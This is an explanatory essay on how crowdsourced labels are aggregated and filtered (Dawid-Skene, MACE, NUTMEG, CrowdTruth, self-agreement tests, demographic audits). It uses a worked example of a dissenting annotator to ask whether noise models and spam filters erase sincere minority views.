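E never misses a comment that the majority finds offensive, but also objects to more than half of the others. With the same 95% ceiling, "offensive" from E multiplies the odds that a comment is offensive by 0.95/0.57, or about 1.7. "Not offensive" from E multiplies the odds that it is not offensive by 0.43/0.05, or about 8.6. As weights, the two answers count for 0.51 and 2.15.

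This is sensible if the aim is to predict what A, B, C and D would say. When someone who objects to many comments lets one pass, it is probably harmless. Passonneau and Carpenter point out more generally that a biased annotator can have low accuracy and still provide plenty of information about the true label. But the model discounts the answer on which E differs from the rest. The three people with E's record still lose to the two with A's record, by 5.89 to 1.52.

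The same pattern appears in real data that Pullin and colleagues analysed, in which five dentists looked for decay on dental X-rays. On 789 teeth, the fifth dentist saw decay and the other four did not. In the fitted model, the first four dentists are very accurate on healthy teeth and less so on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better at recognising decay than health. The model therefore counts most of those 789 findings as false alarms. It may well be right, but we can't rule out from the ratings alone that the fifth dentist was spotting early decay. Examining the teeth directly could help settle that.

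Medical statisticians noticed this problem decades ago. Walter and Irwig fitted a model of this kind to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. By the model's estimate, the second reader missed 36% of the true cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the others, and also raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig said that this reader might be less accurate or might be using different diagnostic strategies. They added that the figures would also fit if the first and third readers tended to make the same mistakes. More generally, they wrote that observers who often disagree with the majority may simply be "using different criteria".

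The method has been used on subjective labels despite their caution. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of short videos for training software to recognise how engaged a viewer is, used Dawid and Skene's model to produce its ground truth for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration.

### MACE and the word "spamming"

Crowdsourcing raised a different worry, that some workers click through tasks without reading them. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) built a noise model, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE), to account for such workers.

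For each label, MACE imagines a hidden switch. With probability θ_j, annotator j gives the true label. Otherwise the annotator is "spamming" and picks a label at random from a personal pattern ξ_j, such as "nearly always the first option". The probability that annotator j gives label l to an item whose true label is k is therefore

θ_j + (1 − θ_j) ξ_j(l) if l = k

(1 − θ_j) ξ_j(l) if l ≠ k

θ_j is the annotator's competence, meaning how often that person gives the true label on purpose rather than by luck while spamming. When there are many possible labels, MACE has fewer quantities to estimate than a full confusion matrix, because each annotator has one competence and one spamming pattern instead of a separate row for every true label.

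Under these rules, a wrong label can only come from spamming, so the model cannot represent an annotator who reads carefully and disagrees. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes this as a deliberate simplification that keeps the focus on spam.

If we take the majority's labels as the truth and ignore any prior assumptions about the annotators, MACE's best fit to E's ten labels is a competence of 3/7, or 43%, with E always choosing "offensive" when spamming. MACE thus models E as someone who pays attention to fewer than half of the comments and clicks "offensive" on the rest. That description would be accurate for a careless annotator who had produced the same labels.

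MACE normally keeps every annotator's labels and weights them by competence, as *What is the ground truth?* (2021) stresses in a study of sound recordings. A low competence score therefore reduces E's influence on the aggregated labels, but some dataset makers also use the scores to exclude annotators.

### When the model is right and the vote is wrong

This counts against noise models only if E's labels are worth keeping. When items do have one true label, the models can recover true labels that a majority vote would miss.

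Gao and Zhou analyse a pool in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses. When 100 annotators label every item, a majority vote is wrong about 15% of the time with ten experts and about 38% of the time with three. The experts always agree with one another, while a guesser agrees with anyone only half of the time. Given enough items, the Dawid-Skene model can use this difference to identify the experts, and its error rate then falls exponentially as the number of experts grows. A consistent minority can therefore win under a noise model, provided that the rest of the pool is inconsistent, but the other four annotators in E's pool agree on everything.

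Tests on real data support the same conclusion. In *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013), researchers added spam ratings from invented annotators to a real dataset. As the spam increased, the mean, the median and the majority vote did significantly worse than models that estimate each annotator's expertise. Passonneau and Carpenter collected labels from up to 25 crowdworkers for each use of a word, to identify which meaning the writer intended. With Dawid and Skene's model, they obtained labels of high estimated certainty for most items, at less than half the cost of the usual approach of using trained annotators.

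The annotator can also be an AI system. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system labels microscope slides of tissue several times, looking at different parts of each slide. An adapted version of Dawid and Skene's model estimated which tissues the system confused, without using the correct answers. A comparison with the system's real errors showed that the estimates included the main ones, such as mistaking heart for other muscle. The model could estimate these errors because each slide really did come from one particular organ.

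Noise models can fail even on questions of fact. Gao and Zhou describe a dataset with a common kind of item and a rare kind. Half of the annotators are right 80% of the time on the common items and guess on the rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. If 100 of 10,000 items are rare, the annotators who are better at the rare items are right only 50.3% of the time overall. The model gives their votes a weight of 0.01 and everyone else's a weight of 1.37, so the annotators who are guessing decide the labels of the rare items.

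There is at least a 30% chance that the model's error amounts to at least an eighth of the rare items, even in a large pool. A majority vote avoids this problem here because, on both kinds of item, half of the pool is usually right and the other half's guesses cancel out. Annotators who know a little-used slang could lose their influence in the same way, because the model scores them mainly on comments where their knowledge doesn't help.

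The models also need enough labels from each person, but many annotators label only a few items. The models tend to be overconfident, too. Pullin and colleagues found that EM-style probability estimates are too close to 0 and 1, and they recommend a slower method that tracks uncertainty. This would make odds such as 87,000 to 1 less extreme, but the model would still allow only one true label per item.

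### NUTMEG: one truth for each group

Allowing for more than one correct answer is difficult. In *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing*, Jin and Zhu (2018) tried to let each worker have a personal correct answer and also make mistakes, but found that either part of the model could explain all of the variation by itself. An unusual answer could equally well be an unusual opinion or a mistake. To separate the two, they had to limit the number of distinct sets of preferences and let the model sort workers into groups.

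*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) takes annotators' groups as an input. Its model works like MACE, except that each item has a separate true label for each group. An annotator who is paying attention gives their own group's true label, and one who is spamming picks labels from a personal pattern, as in MACE. Members of a group that consistently objects to a kind of joke can therefore keep a high competence, but a member who departs from the group at random still loses competence.

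The researchers tested the model on simulated data, where the truth is known. The simulation had 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so annotators gave about 17 labels each on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups held opposite views from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%.

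As the two groups' views diverged, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two related models stayed accurate for the majority but got worse at recovering the minority's labels. This was unavoidable because each produces only one label per item. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, although it did less well for the minority. Raising the spamming rate from 0 to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy for the minority by about four points.

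NUTMEG also estimated competence more accurately. Across all runs, the average correlation between estimated and actual competence was 0.81 for NUTMEG and 0.58 for MACE. MACE's lower correlation supports the suspicion that it scores disagreement as poor work. However, the averages include runs in which the groups disagreed on most or all items, which would be unusual in practice. The simulated annotators also matched NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, with two known groups and one truth in each, so the test favoured NUTMEG.

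NUTMEG also erred in the opposite direction. When the groups disagreed on very few items, it overestimated how many. A dataset maker could therefore use it on a task with no real difference between groups and still find differences.

Recovering the views of a small group takes many more labels per item. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the spamming rate was 10%. For a group that made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its views with 92% accuracy. For a group that made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 labels per item. With only five, about 59% of items would have no annotator from the smaller group. The 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because assigning the majority's true labels to the minority would be right 80% of the time.

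Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real annotations from POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records its annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained language models on labels from NUTMEG, MACE or a majority vote, or on every annotator's labels separately. They then checked how closely each model's predictions matched ratings from different groups of new annotators. The models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest for politeness, but there was no significant difference between the methods for offensiveness.

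Ivey and colleagues think the offensiveness ratings may not vary systematically between demographic groups. In the examples they read, people disagreed about matters such as whether an encouraging remark is offensive if it contains a swear word. This result is awkward for the approach, since offensiveness is one of the tasks most often cited as a case where single labels erase minority views. But it does not justify single labels, because people can disagree sincerely and consistently without their views differing by age or race.

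How NUTMEG scores E depends on how the dataset maker groups the annotators. If E is grouped with A, B, C and D because they are all the same age, the model assumes one truth for the group and again treats E as a spammer more than half of the time. If E is the only member of a group, E's labels become that group's truth. E then gets an excellent competence score, but so would someone who clicked "offensive" at every mention of a nationality, because the group has no one else to compare them with. NUTMEG can protect E's view only if several people who share it are in the same group and label the same items.

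To form the groups, someone has to ask annotators for personal details and store them safely. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label instead, but did not test this. It would avoid collecting personal details, but careless workers who used the same shortcut might form a group with its own "truth". Very small groups are a problem either way. In the POPQUORN experiment, the researchers left out groups that had supplied 5% of the labels or less.

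### Why the fairness theorems don't settle the question

A recent set of proofs seems to offer reassurance about aggregation. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, studied whether combined labels treat two groups of items differently. A group might be all the comments that mention a minority, for example. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap:

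gap = |P(label = 1 given group 1) − P(label = 1 given group 0)|

If 30% of comments that mention the minority and 10% of other comments are marked as toxic, the gap is 0.20. Singer and colleagues prove that the gap in the aggregated labels approaches the gap in the true labels exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This holds for a majority vote if reliable annotators make up for unreliable ones. For the best possible weighted vote, it is enough that the annotators are not all close to guessing.

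In small crowds, majority voting can widen the gap. Singer and colleagues proved an upper limit on the vote's gap that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators if every annotator is biased in the same direction. In one simulation, voting widened the gap with fewer than 15 annotators, and most datasets have far fewer than that per item.

The theorems are useful when a true label exists. One of the study's datasets asks people to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and after two years there is an answer that doesn't depend on the annotators. Other datasets ask whether a comment is toxic or is hate speech. For these, the proof that aggregation approaches the fairness of the true labels assumes that true labels exist. If people disagree about what counts as toxic, they also disagree about what the aggregated labels should approach.

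The theorems also concern the people or topics that an item mentions, not the people who label it, so a dataset could have no gap even if every label from a minority of its annotators were ignored. Singer and colleagues call annotators who are right less than half the time "adversarial", and by the majority's standard E is never right on the four jokes.

Two sets of labels can have the same gap even if they disagree about every comment in one group, as the table of ten comments shows. Let group 1 be the four jokes about nationalities and group 0 the other six comments. The majority labels none of the jokes and half of the other comments as offensive, so the gap is 0.50. E labels all of the jokes and half of the other comments as offensive, so the gap is also 0.50.

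Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the true labels may themselves be unfair, so their algorithm, FairCrowd, adjusts the aggregated labels until the gap is below a chosen limit while keeping as much accuracy as possible. For the ten comments, one way to close the gap completely would be to mark two of the four jokes as offensive, a label that none of the five annotators gave them.

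## Removing careless annotators without removing dissenters

Many dataset makers delete everything a seemingly careless annotator submitted, rather than giving it less weight, as a noise model does. This is sometimes justified, because a person who clicks through 2,000 comments without reading them adds only noise. But most filters detect carelessness by looking for unusual labels, so they can also remove E, whose labels are unusual too.

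### How the usual filters score people

The most direct way to filter out careless annotators is to mix a few test questions with known answers into the task and drop anyone who gets too many wrong. This works if everyone who reads the question would give the same answer. The threat in comment 1 and the thanks in comment 10 would make good test questions, and E would pass both. The joke in comment 3 would make a bad one, because its "known" answer is only what most annotators said.

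Other filters need no answer key. One calculates each annotator's average Cohen's kappa with everyone else and removes the lowest scorers. On the ten comments, A, B, C and D each average 0.83 and E averages 0.31. Another removes annotators whose competence, as estimated by MACE, is below a set minimum. MACE's estimate for E was 43%.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the true label at all. For two labels, their score is

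score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Sensitivity is the share of offensive comments that an annotator marks as offensive, and specificity is the share of harmless comments that the annotator marks as harmless. Annotators who label every comment correctly score 1, as do those who have swapped the two buttons, while annotators who flip a coin or always click "offensive" score 0.

Measured against the majority, E has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 3/7, which gives a score of 0.18. Raykar and Yu point out that, unlike plain accuracy, their score doesn't change with the share of offensive items. But E's score, like its estimated accuracy, falls as jokes about nationalities make up more of the harmless comments. If every harmless comment were such a joke, E would score 0, the same as the coin-flipper.

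CrowdTruth, a set of scores from researchers who expect disagreement, tries to be fairer. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, treat disagreement as a possible sign of a poor worker, an ambiguous item or an unclear label, and they score all three together. A worker's score is

worker's score = agreement with other workers × agreement with the combined answer

Workers lose fewer points for disagreeing about an ambiguous item than about a clear one. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of a worker who disagrees with 19 others and loses many points, while workers lose fewer on an item that splits them evenly. This protects workers on contested items, but members of a small group are often alone against many, so they can still lose many points.

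Suppose both parts of E's score are weighted averages, and an item's clarity is the share of worker pairs that agree on it. Six of the ten pairs agree on each joke, so its clarity is 0.6. E starts with a score of 0.51, while the others have 0.91. CrowdTruth then repeats the calculation, giving low scorers less influence over which items count as ambiguous. As E's influence falls, the jokes' clarity rises, so disagreeing about them lowers a worker's score more. E ends with 0.44 and the others with 0.94.

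E therefore comes last on every score that relies only on the labels.

### What happened when researchers filtered two datasets

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three of these filters on data that still included the spammers. Such data are rare, and they could use only two of the 22 datasets they considered, mostly because the others did not identify the spammers or no longer included the spammers' labels.

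One was DICES-350, the chatbot conversations described earlier. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States each rate all 350 conversations for safety, and marked 19 of the raters as low-quality. The other was a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 207 responses about the workers' experiences. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 questions with a seven-point scale and counted 40 respondents as spammers.

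They ranked the annotators by MACE competence, CrowdTruth score or average kappa, then removed increasing numbers of the lowest scorers. For comparison, they also removed people at random. Each time, they checked how many people the filter had classified correctly, how varied the remaining labels were, and how far each item's average label was from the average among genuine annotators.

Removing nobody classifies about 85% of annotators correctly on DICES and 81% on the survey, because most people aren't spammers. On the survey, no filter did better. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and best at around 2 to 4%. But 4% of the 123 annotators is about five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data. CrowdTruth and random removal soon did worse than removing nobody.

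Filtering also shifted the average labels. On the survey, they hardly changed until a filter had removed about 5% of the annotators, after which all three filters moved them further from the genuine annotators' averages. On DICES, CrowdTruth caused this drift much faster than the other filters. It also reduced the variety of labels the most on both datasets, although it was designed to allow for disagreement.

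Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels. The figure comes from two datasets in which 15% and 19% of the annotators were spammers, so it shouldn't be a fixed quota. If a third of the annotators answered at random, a filter could usefully remove many more.

The filters did poorly because most real spammers had label patterns and scores like everyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than genuine annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. To examine this, the researchers replaced the real spammers with invented ones. All three filters caught invented spammers who clicked at random. When the invented spammers always gave the most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE caught them all on DICES but failed on the survey, where the same answer was the most popular for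 most questions, so the spammers looked competent.

On the ten comments, someone who always clicks "not offensive" matches the majority seven times, while E matches it six times, so a filter that used raw agreement would remove E first. Kappa corrects for this here, since the constant clicker would score 0 and E scores 0.31. But in the experiment, kappa was no better than CrowdTruth at catching such people.

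The finding that spammers are less random is partly circular for DICES. Aroyo and colleagues gave two examples of what counted as low-quality work: finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. People who give every conversation the same label are bound to look unusually consistent, and someone who clicked at random but took a normal amount of time might have escaped notice. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by reading people's free-text answers to find spam, but the cluster of repetitive spammers was clearest on DICES.

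Removing people who disagree raises agreement whether or not they were careless, so higher agreement after filtering isn't evidence that the filter worked. Choosing which items to count can also raise agreement. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* gives the example of AffectNet, a collection of photographs of faces. Annotators agreed much more about how positive an expression was when the researchers counted only images whose emotion the annotators had agreed on.

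Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding evidence that doesn't depend on the labels, such as the time people take and their answers to clear test questions. These checks help, but people can get around them. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum time, they often do something else until it has passed. They were also frustrated by unexplained rejections and very concerned about their approval rates, which determine what work they can get. Someone who may lose pay for disagreeing has a reason to guess what the others will say, so a strict agreement filter could suppress dissent before anyone records it.

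### How much of the disagreement is a view at all

Dissent is worth protecting only if the dissenters mean what they say. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers often barely correlated. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Annotators also sometimes change their answers when they label the same item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label 50 items for each of four tasks, then label the same items again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same answer 74.2% of the time, which is the source of the figure of about 25% inconsistent responses mentioned earlier. Corrected for chance, their consistency was only 0.23, measured by kappa.

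When annotators judged whether a text was offensive, two different people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time. If annotators had no lasting differences, we would expect these figures to be about equal. The gap between them roughly implies that lasting differences account for only about a fifth of the disagreement between people.

A few careless workers can't explain this, because everyone's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%. However, the researchers chose items that had divided earlier annotators, so people may be more consistent on ordinary items. Sixteen people is also a small sample, and an average over 50 items can hide the fact that someone like E is consistent on one kind of joke.

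Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They studied PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbots' replies on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgments people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. Because they looked only at cases where the ratings differed, these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

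They then asked whether inconsistency affects safety labels in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Filtering out the less consistent people reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so the inconsistency wasn't random noise that would cancel out.

The strength of this case for filtering depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. The annotators hadn't rated any request twice, so the measure compared their ratings of different requests. A careful annotator who considers one privacy question innocent and another dangerous would therefore look inconsistent,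 while someone who gave every privacy question a 90 would look very consistent.

The less consistent people were also more permissive, so the filter removed a lenient standard as well as any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues ran a simulation with five annotators per request. The majority label changed for 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half, so neither half reproduced the full pool's labels. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a model trained on the labels.

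The objection is therefore right that not every minority judgment is a perspective worth preserving. But it also applies to the majority's labels, since the same inconsistent annotators produced both. Testing which judgments are stable is better than deleting the minority's.

### Asking the same person again

The simplest test is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. At their example price of 50 cents per label, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

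Few researchers check whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that reported the time between labelings had repeated the items in the same session, when people may remember their answers. Two studies that compared different intervals found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

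Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary annotators. With 20 repeats, a person whose real self-agreement is 75% could easily score from 55% to 95%, so removing someone for scoring 70% when the next person scored 80% would be a mistake.

A changed answer doesn't prove carelessness, either. A joke near a person's limit may seem acceptable on one day and not on another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference, which is still worth recording.

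A stable answer also doesn't prove that the person has read the item. Someone who always clicks "offensive" gives stable answers, and so does someone who looks only for the names of nationalities. The same applies to language models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that repeated runs of a language model agreed very closely, and warns that high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels.

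Misread instructions are harder to detect. In the same study, some batches of students' labels varied so much that the researchers concluded the students had misinterpreted the guidelines. The researchers then added a warning for the crowdworkers who did the task later. But a person who misreads an instruction the same way every time produces stable labels, so the mistake wouldn't show up as variation.

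Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would also show why people disagree. An item would count as subjective if annotators were consistent with themselves but not with each other, and as ambiguous or difficult if they were inconsistent in both ways. Two researchers then classified the items without using the agreement scores. Their classifications didn't match the scores, and the researchers often disagreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. Repeating items can therefore show whether a label is stable, but it doesn't reliably show why annotators disagree.

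### Asking for reasons and checking them later

Asking annotators to explain their labels is a more informative test. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset this way. Each item has two statements, and annotators decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

1. Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could choose several labels for an item, but they had to write a one-sentence reason for each. This produced 1,933 reasons.
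2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each item, without names. Their own were among them.
3. For each pair, they judged whether the reason made sense for the label.
4. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it for that item still accepted their own reason.

In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". A month later that annotator rejected the reason, presumably because a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason, but the label still counted as an error because the annotator who gave it had rejected the reason.

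The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons, or 89%. After the researchers removed the errors, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. The check found at least one mistake in 38% of the items, but most of the variation remained. The items came from a set that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so both errors and variation are probably more common here than they would be in ordinary text.

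The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which kept a reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. Agreement rose further, to 0.69. But this rule brings back the majority vote, because it discards any reading that only one person finds convincing, however carefully that person defends it. For questions of opinion, the annotator's own second judgment is the safer test.

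Even annotators' own judgments can be unreliable, because they see the others' reasons before they judge their own. Some may give in to the group, and others may defend a careless click with a plausible reason. A reason the annotator writes while labelling is still better evidence than an outsider's guess, and Pandya and colleagues based their 69% figure on such guesses. Annotators can also highlight the words that influenced them, as they did for the hate-speech dataset HateXplain.

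Annotators' reasons are useful even when their labels match. Four people who all call a joke harmless may each have a different idea of what "offensive" means. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* sorts annotators' explanations by type of reasoning, and builds on earlier work about people who chose the same label for different reasons.

The method is slow. The VariErr annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly five minutes per item for each person. The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, so crowdworkers might write worse reasons. A dataset maker could save time by asking for reasons only on items where people disagree.

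### Changing the question and asking more people

People can react to the wording of an item instead of its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues found two requests in PluriHarms that asked how to manipulate a nuclear reactor while disabling its safety systems. One annotator rated the harm of the first as 100 and the second as 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, but by 15 points or less in 70.8%.

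To test for this, the dataset maker writes two versions of an item with the same content but different wording, and the same person labels both, several days apart. Showing the versions to different people is easier, but it mixes the effect of the wording with differences between the people. The two versions can also differ in ways that matter to some readers. One researcher decided which PluriHarms requests were equivalent, and someone who knows about reactors might disagree.

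Each annotator should also see the items in a random order. Xu and Jurgens cite studies in which order effects, tiredness and a growing tendency to settle for a good-enough answer changed people's responses during a task. If everyone sees the jokes last, annotators who seem tolerant of them may only be tired. Random ordering doesn't remove these effects, but it spreads them over all the items.

The test can show that a person's answer changes with the wording or the order, but not which answer reflects what the person thinks. It also misses people who consistently interpret the question in their own way. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive, and both would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews to find such differences.

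The remaining option is to collect more labels. More labels from the same person show whether a pattern continues on new items, and labels from more people show how common a view is. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite a project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, and disagreement persisted on most of them. If one annotator in five objects to a joke, the share of the population who would object could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. If 20 in 100 object, it is probably between 13% and 29%. But adding annotators doesn't show whether they considered their answers.

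### A decision about annotator E

With only ten comments, the dataset maker can't use the filters to decide reliably whether to remove E. Removing E would also cut one annotator in five, much more than the 5% that Fleisig and colleagues consider safe.

E's labels rule out some explanations. E used both buttons, so E doesn't always give the same answer. E also gave the expected label on all six comments that don't involve a nationality, which someone flipping a coin would do only about once in 64 attempts. The remaining explanations are a shortcut, an unstable reaction, a misread instruction and a sincere objection to jokes about nationality.

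Two weeks later, the dataset maker sends E the ten comments again, mixed with 20 new ones in random order. Ten of the new comments are jokes that rely on national stereotypes, and five of these don't name a nationality ("You know what they're like over there, always late"). The other ten are harmless comments that name one ("The Danish team trains on Tuesdays"). E also writes a reason for each "offensive" label.

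| Explanation | Old jokes, second time | New jokes that name no nationality | Harmless mentions of a nationality | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at every nationality | Same labels | Not offensive | Offensive | Remove E |
| Has no settled reaction | Labels often change | Mixed | Not offensive | Keep E, but treat the labels on jokes as uncertain |
| Misread the instructions | Same labels | Offensive | Not offensive | Explain the task and ask E to relabel |
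| Objects to the stereotypes | Same labels | Offensive | Not offensive | Keep E |

Suppose E again marks three of the four old jokes as offensive, and also marks nine of the ten new jokes and none of the harmless mentions. The one changed answer is no reason to remove E, because E's self-agreement on the old jokes is 75%, about the average that Abercrombie and colleagues found. E's answers on the new comments rule out the shortcut.

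The last two explanations predict the same labels, so the dataset maker has to compare E's reasons with the instructions. E writes that the jokes treat a whole people as lazy or stingy. If annotators were asked what they personally find offensive, that is a valid answer, and E's labels should stay. If the guidelines define "offensive" as an insult aimed at another reader, E has applied the wrong definition, and the labels on the jokes are errors, although E was neither careless nor insincere. The dataset maker should then explain the definition and ask E to label the jokes again. E's labels on the other six comments are fine in both cases.

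If E's labels stay, the next step is to show the jokes to more people, because it is hard to estimate from one objector among five how many others would object.

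## Checking whose views the combined labels match

A real project might have hundreds of annotators instead of five, and some will disagree with the majority as often as E does. An audit can show whether these annotators come from every part of the pool or mostly from one group, such as older people or people from one country. A dataset maker needs each annotator's separate labels and some information about who the annotators are to run an audit.

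### How to run the audit

1. Take an annotator and an item that this person labelled, and work out the item's aggregated label from the other annotators' labels alone. If they tie, toss a coin. Dropping tied items would remove the contested items that matter most here.
2. Do this for all of the annotator's items, then calculate Cohen's kappa between the annotator's labels and the recalculated ones.
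3. Repeat for every annotator and average the kappas within each group. Each person then counts once, however many items they labelled.
4. Shuffle the group memberships among the annotators at random, without changing their labels, and recalculate the gap between the groups. After a few thousand shuffles, count how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

The last step is a permutation test. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses one because common significance tests assume that labels are independent, which isn't true of labels from the same person or on the same item.

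This test can't produce convincing evidence from a tiny pool of annotators. If E is the only member of a group among five annotators, a shuffle puts E back in that group one time in five, so the p-value can't fall below 0.20. If a group has two members in a pool of ten and they have the two lowest kappas, only one of the 45 possible pairs is that extreme, so the p-value is 0.02.

An audit that compares many groups will also find some gaps by chance. With 20 comparisons and no real differences, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05. Statistical corrections can account for this, and *GRASP* reports its results with and without one.

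### Leaving out the annotator's own vote

The first step matters because each annotator's own vote helps decide the majority label. If three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each disagrees with the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer, which happens a quarter of the time. Each therefore agrees with the majority 75% of the time. When their own vote is left out, the figure is 50%, the rate expected from random answers.

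| Annotators per item | Agreement, own vote counted | Kappa, own vote counted | Agreement, own vote left out | Kappa, own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.38 | 50% | 0 |
| 11 | 62% | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 101 | 54% | 0.08 | 50% | 0 |

Counting a person's own vote in the majority can also make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose each item has three annotators. One person matches each of the other two 80% of the time, and another person does so 60% of the time, with each match independent. If their own votes count, they match the majority 96% and 84% of the time, a gap of 12 points. Without their own votes, they match it 80% and 60% of the time, a gap of 20 points.

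Another way around the problem is to use a reference label that the annotators didn't help produce. Aroyo and colleagues included safety labels from in-house experts in DICES, the set of chatbot conversations described earlier. Comparing each group's labels with the experts' would show which groups agree with the experts, but not which groups' labels prevail in the majority vote.

### The 2021 audit

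Prabhakaran and colleagues published the first widely cited audit of this kind in 2021, as part of their case for releasing annotator-level labels. They examined eight yes-or-no tasks from three datasets: one task on hate speech, one on sentiment, and six on whether a comment expresses a particular emotion.

The majority label for "joy" matched most annotators' labels about equally well. For "disgust", 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. On the sentiment task, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label.

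Some of the individual kappas for "disgust" may be close to meaningless. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the annotators of this emotion dataset labelled from 3 to 4,800 items each. If an annotator labelled only three comments, and neither they nor the majority marked any of them as disgust, kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

A low kappa can also come from careless work, so Prabhakaran and colleagues checked whether low kappas were more common in some groups. Only the sentiment dataset had the demographic information they needed. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Men and women didn't differ significantly, and neither did moderates (0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38). The researchers didn't compare age groups,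 although the dataset came from a study of age-related bias.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where kappas had a standard deviation of about 0.26. If kappas follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen White annotator would have a higher kappa than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. An audit with the same spread would need roughly 420 annotators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this small.

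Prabhakaran and colleagues also appear to have counted each annotator's own vote. They define the majority label as the one that at least half of an item's annotators chose, and they mention no step that removes the annotator being compared. The sentiment texts had about four labels each. On a balanced task with four annotators per item, an annotator who labeled by coin toss would get a kappa of 0.38 if their own vote counted, so averages of 0.42 and 0.37 are weak evidence of how well the majority label represents anyone. The gap between the averages is more informative, and counting own votes has probably shrunk it.

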